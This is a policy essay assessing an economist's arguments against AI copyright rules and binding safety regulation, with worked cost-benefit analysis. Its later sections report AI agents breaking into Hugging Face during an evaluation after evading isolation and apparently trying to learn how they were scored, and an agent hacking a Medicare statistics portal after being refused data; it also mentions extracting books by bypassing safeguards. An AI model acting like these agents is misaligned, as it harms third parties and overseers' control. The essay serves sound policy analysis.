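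Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it could produce nearly all the rest.

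Commercial products' safeguards against this do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, recovered about 77 per cent of the same novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing any safeguards. They recovered 96 per cent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing them, but only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers were trying to extract the text, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary users receive it. But the results show that Berg's claim is too general, because a model can learn from most books and still copy a few.

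Courts have disagreed about what this means in law. In November 2025 the English High Court rejected the photo agency Getty Images' argument that an image model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the images. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised.

Berg's comparison with a browser cache is about an earlier stage. A browser saves a temporary copy of a web page to display it quickly. Australian law has provisions on some temporary copies, but the courts have not yet applied them to AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Copyright and AI*. The analogy fits the copies a computer holds briefly in memory while processing a passage better than it fits the training collection, which a developer may keep for months and use again for the next model. A cache also helps someone read a page that its publisher has put online,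 whereas a training collection helps a company build a product that may compete with the publisher.

### Pirated books and the US rulings

Berg's distinction between training and piracy matches a US ruling from two months earlier. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup decided that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, a broad American defence that Australia does not have. AppleInsider's *Courts say AI training on copyrighted material is legal* reports that he did not extend fair use to keeping a library of pirated books, even if Anthropic never trained on them or later bought copies. Another California judge found for Meta the same month but said that copying books for training would often be illegal.

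Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The settlement supports Berg's preference for after-the-fact rules, since authors obtained this payment under ordinary copyright law. But it did not establish that developers must pay to train on books they acquire lawfully.

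The rulings help him less in Australia, where a court would probably need Parliament to write a new exception before it could permit training. An American judge could permit it by applying fair use, an old and flexible doctrine.

Creators objected strongly to that idea, although their published replies address the Productivity Commission or the AI industry and do not name Berg. According to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*, the Commission received 728 submissions after its interim report, and bodies representing musicians, songwriters and authors were among the critics. The advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, in *No consent and no compensation* (2025), pointed to EU law, which lets creators refuse to have their work used and requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

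A creator can also accept that models learn and still object. If a model trained on an illustrator's work makes cheap substitutes for it, the illustrator loses income even if the model never reproduces a picture. Alsup answered that copyright does not exist to "protect authors against competition". Berg needs a similar answer, because the claim that models learn does not address lost income.

### The argument from competition with China

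Berg's claim about China is true only if copyright rules would hold back developers in democratic countries, Chinese developers would ignore them, and the difference would affect who leads in AI. This might be a serious argument in the United States, where several leading developers are based, but it is much weaker in Australia because copyright is territorial. If a company trains a model in an American data centre, Australian authors will find it very hard to assert their rights, as Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* explains. Australia's refusal to create an exception therefore does little to stop American companies from competing with Chinese ones.

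US technology firms, the subject of a column Berg wrote in February 2025, would be among the main beneficiaries of an Australian copyright exception. If Australia refuses one, they can train their models in the US. The likelier harm to Australia is that it loses data centres and local AI developers to countries with looser rules. That is a reasonable economic argument for an exception, and it does not depend on China.

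The creators' position is also weaker because a strict Australian rule protects them only against training in Australia. The EU tries to close this gap by applying its copyright requirements to any model offered in Europe, wherever the developer trained it. Doing the same would be riskier for a country as small as Australia, because developers could more easily stay out of its market.

### What the Australian government decided

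The government never supported the exception. The arts minister, Tony Burke, said in August 2025 that it had "no plans, no intention, no appetite" to weaken copyright, as Open Forum's *Standing up to the AI steamroller* (2025) reports. On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. An official reference group was asked to examine a paid licensing scheme instead.

In 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further by announcing a mandatory national framework for AI, due by early 2027, with no copyright exemption for training. Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* points out that this comes too late for many existing works, because developers have already trained models on them.

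The government still has to decide how payment would work. A developer cannot easily negotiate with every author, photographer and songwriter whose work it wants to use, and Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* predicts that individual deals will be hard to achieve at scale. Under collective licensing, a single body would grant permission for many works and share the fees among their owners. Institutional economists like Berg would recognise this as a way to reduce transaction costs. An exception for text and data mining would reduce them further, but creators would receive nothing.

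### What the two objections have in common

Berg thought that New South Wales needed no new rules for workplace software because older laws already covered the harms. On copyright, he saw the older law as the obstacle, so he was not simply defending the status quo. He also did not oppose all regulation in either column. He accepted that laws on surveillance and discrimination would continue to apply at work, and he did not use his argument about AI training to excuse piracy.

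In both cases Berg objected to a rule triggered by a technical step, such as using an algorithm or making a copy, whether or not that step hurts anyone. Such rules tend to be too broad at first and can become outdated as the technology changes. Narrower rules could avoid much of this problem. New South Wales could have limited its new duty to systems that automatically assign work or penalise workers, which would have covered the delivery apps and warehouse targets but not email. A copyright law could likewise focus on models that reproduce protected text or replace the works they learned from. Berg's objections to the two laws give him little reason to oppose rules like these.

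## How his argument fares against the AI safety case for binding rules

Berg's August 2025 columns dealt with harms that a court or an employer can largely put right, such as an unfair roster or an unpaid royalty. Campaigners for binding AI safety rules worry most about frontier models, the most capable yet built, and about irreparable harms. Most of them do not mention Berg, and the statements quoted below respond to a position he shares with many others, not to him.

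### The case for binding rules

The safety case for binding rules begins with the size of the possible harm. A very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. It could also pursue a goal its developers never intended and evade their attempts to stop it. At worst, people would permanently lose control of AI, or die out. In a May 2026 lecture, Andrew Leigh, a federal minister and former economist, named rogue AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* quotes his description of extinction: "No survivors, no recovery, no second act." Leigh also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction within a hundred years. Ord's figure is a personal judgement and covers every cause, not only AI.

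If a model did a trillion dollars' worth of damage, its developer could lose no more than the company was worth, and the victims would bear most of the cost. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that stops to test may lose customers to one that does not. Donnelly pointed out in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI, though rivals, both wanted slower development with time for outside evaluation. If neither will slow down alone, a rule that binds both could give them what they want. But large developers may also like rules that burden smaller competitors, so their agreement may be partly self-interested.

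Lawsuits and trial and error both depend on people surviving the first failure, and the safety case concerns failures they might not survive. Its advocates can therefore justify a rule without showing that catastrophe is likely, but they must show that the chance is large enough, given the size of the harm, to outweigh the rule's drawbacks.

### What Berg has written on catastrophic risk

The 2023 submission mentions the open letter on pausing AI only in a footnote, as an example of calls to slow down. The letter's signatories asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, partly because people might lose control of their civilisation. The Future of Life Institute published the letter. Allen and colleagues do not discuss loss of control. They describe generative AI applications as "not standalone solutions but tools", which need a person to prompt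 them and judge the results. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but it fits the agents of 2026 poorly, because they can work for long periods with nobody checking each step.

The co-authors also cite a 2023 paper by Berg, Sinclair Davidson and Jason Potts called *Institutions to Constrain Chaotic Robots*. Its subtitle, "Why Generative AI Needs Blockchain", names a technological remedy rather than a legal one. Berg's 2026 book covers alignment and "doomerism", but its published description does not include his answer to the argument from irreversible harm. Web searches found nothing else by him from 2024 or 2026 on catastrophic risk, and nothing on the year's two best-known AI incidents or the regulator the government proposed afterwards.

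Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) called for continuous "communication, coordination and cooperation" among countries, developers and professional bodies to head off risks as they develop. But competing developers have little reason to cooperate when caution loses them customers. The approach also works best for risks that develop slowly enough to give warning.

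### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while the company was evaluating their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

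The Australian incident happened first but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. In *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, White calls this the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

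Neither incident was close to a catastrophe. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, and Albanese described the effect on privacy as minor. An agent that enters a statistics portal is also very different from one that nobody can stop. The incidents better support the narrower claims that developers can lose control of agents without anyone intending it, and that the consequences can affect people who never chose to use the product. The submission's advice to users could not have helped Services Australia, which runs Medicare, because the agency was not a user.

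Given how both incidents turned out, someone who shares Berg's premises could reasonably call them lessons that did little harm, the kind that trial and error is supposed to provide. They are harder to defend as permissionless innovation, because Hugging Face and Services Australia had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and classical liberals have long wanted the law to protect property against intruders.

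### The proposed regulator and the unions' licence

Albanese announced the government's response on 10 November 2026. A new regulator would enforce safety and security standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists further obligations under consideration, including a duty to manage serious risks and publish a safety framework.

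None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. On the same day it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, but most of these are for officials to consider changes. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date.

The unions had asked for more. In September Donnelly called for a licensing regime covering AI products sold in Australia, run by a stronger AI Safety Institute. Licensed developers would have to undergo regular safety audits, build guardrails against high-risk uses and report major incidents. The government could ultimately ban a model that caused harm by operating unsafely. Much of this is continuing supervision, and it overlaps with what Albanese proposed two months later. The main difference is that under Donnelly's scheme,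 developers would have to take steps to reduce serious risks before they could sell a model in Australia. The government's plan, as announced, would give companies duties but would not require approval before a release.

Berg wrote in The Spectator Australia in 2025 that the federal government was choosing between "a big, economy-wide bill" and dealing with problems as they came. The regulator would fall between the two. The government proposed it after a problem had appeared and limited it to frontier companies, so it would not cover a shop using a chatbot or an employer using rostering software. It would still be an advance rule, because it would apply before the next harm. Because it would cover only a few very large companies, it also carries less risk of the capture that Berg and his co-authors saw as a danger in licensing.

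The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. A licence that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered either incident. Security duties that cover development could have applied to both, although an Australian regulator would have had to enforce them against work done overseas.

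### Who holds the relevant knowledge

Hayek's knowledge problem applies well to the uses of AI. A Sydney accountant and a Perth mine manager will discover different uses, and no agency could list them in advance.

Knowledge about the dangers of frontier models is distributed differently, with a few companies holding most of it in test results and records of what their agents did. OpenAI was able to describe the Medicare breach in a short email. The government didn't know about the breach for most of the year's middle months because nobody had told it, and a law can change that. OpenAI itself may have known no more than the government for up to eight weeks, since it documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

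In August 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety reported in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that 80 per cent of respondents to an expert survey judged the government's measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate. The group favours regulation, and the respondents may have too, but they identified this general type of harm ten months before an agent entered the Medicare portal.

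Recognising a danger is easier than knowing which technical rule would reduce it, and Berg's doubts about regulators are more convincing on the second task. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compares the A$29.9 million budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute with about A$460 million for its British counterpart and the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. With so small a budget, the Australian institute will depend heavily on what developers choose to show it, unless the law gives it a right to see more.

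### A worked comparison of waiting and precaution

Both sides accept that a government can make a mistake in either direction. Berg fears losing benefits that nobody will ever see, while safety advocates fear a disaster that nobody can reverse. A simple formula shows what would have to be true for each to be right. Precaution is worth its cost when:

p × (1 − r) × e × H > c × B

Here p is the chance of the harm, H is its size, r is the share of the harm that people could correct later, and e is the share of the remainder that the rules would prevent. B is the total benefit of the technology, and c is the share of that benefit lost because of the rules.

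The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. B is 100 in every row and c is 0.2 in the first three, so the loss from the rules in those three rows is 20.

| Case | p | r | e | H | Harm prevented | Cost of rules | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 20 | Wait |
| Catastrophic harm | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | Precaution |
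| Catastrophic harm, ineffective rules | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 10 | 20 | Wait |
| Catastrophic harm, ineffective but cheap rules (c = 0.05) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | Precaution |

In the ordinary case, even perfect rules (e = 1) would not be worthwhile, because they would prevent only 10 units of harm. This result depends on how much of the harm people can correct later. If they could correct none of it, the original rules would prevent 25 units and precaution would be the better choice. The formula therefore supports Berg more strongly on a faulty chatbot than on a harm of the same size that kills someone.

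In the catastrophic case, rules that cost 20 are worth having if they prevent more than a tenth of the harm (e > 0.1). Berg argues that officials who do not understand the technology will write rules that miss the real dangers and block uses nobody has thought of yet. This amounts to claiming that e is low and c is high. He needs both claims, because a rule that prevents only a twentieth of the harm can still be worthwhile if it costs little, as the last row shows.

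The formula has a weakness that helps Berg's side. Nobody can measure H for a disaster that has never happened, and a large enough guess will justify almost any restriction. With H at 1,000,000 and e at 0.5, a one-in-ten-thousand chance is enough to outweigh a cost of 20. Safety advocates therefore need evidence about p, and the 2026 incidents provide only a little. Strict rules could even make e negative if they moved development to countries with less oversight.

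The leading developers train their models outside Australia, so Australian rules can do more to protect Australian computers than to prevent a global disaster. For the worst harms, e may therefore be low however much Australian officials know. Donnelly answers that some country has to move first and that Australia should work with other democracies. That could raise e considerably if larger countries followed, but very little otherwise.

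### Whether reporting, testing or liability could help cheaply

Incident reporting is probably the least burdensome of the available rules, and the Medicare case shows roughly what it could achieve. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. At least 29 of those days came after the company had documented the incident, so a duty to report promptly could have saved about a month. It would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the breach unless it also made the company look sooner. The government was also slow. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

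Reporting also strengthens Berg's argument for learning by experience. Suppose the 2 per cent risk in the illustration and the cost of the rules are both spread evenly over ten years, so each year of rules costs 2 units. If e is 0.05, a year of rules prevents only 1 unit of harm, so it makes sense to wait. If a year's experience would raise e to 0.5, rules would prevent 10 units in each later year and would then be worth adopting. But a government learns from that year only if companies tell it what went wrong. The review suggested protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, as Australia already does to some extent for cyber attacks. This would encourage disclosure but could make it harder to punish a careless company.

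Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, points out in The AIMN's collection of responses that a report arrives after the breach. He calls the Medicare case "a permissions failure". The agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop, so when one route was closed it looked for another. Arora wants every company to document what an agent may do unsupervised and what needs a person's approval. An agent that was refused access to a system would have to stop and report back.

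This proposal avoids much of the knowledge problem, because officials do not need to know the best uses of AI to require that an agent stay out of computers it has no permission to enter. But developers may not be able to make agents obey. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents isolated before the Hugging Face attack. Arora would also make companies justify using especially powerful agents before deploying them, which is closer to the precaution that Berg opposes and would cost more.

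Through independent testing, a regulator could learn what a model can do before the public finds out. The direct cost is small for a frontier developer, since one per cent of OpenAI's 2025 research spending would be US$190 million. Delay is the larger burden. If evaluators work while development continues, c stays low, but a regulator that cannot hold back a dangerous model may prevent little. Giving it that power would raise both e and c. The Hugging Face attack also raises concerns about the tests themselves. A good result means less if the agents have worked out how to score well, and a test of hacking skills can cause harm if the agents escape the test environment.

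Liability fits Berg's preference for after-the-fact rules best, because it leaves companies free to choose their own precautions. But existing law has gaps. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. The review asked officials to explore an offence that would apply when a model causes harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Geoff Webb, another Monash researcher, wants the law to make clear that those who create and deploy AI systems are responsible for what the systems do. Under such a rule, the developer, which knows most about its model, would have to decide what precautions are reasonable, but a court would later need enough expertise to judge that decision.

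The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines would be enough, because the companies are too wealthy for them to matter, and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. But no company is wealthy enough to pay for the largest harms, and economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Personal criminal liability could still influence executives who don't fear a fine, but only if they expect a court to be able to try them afterwards.
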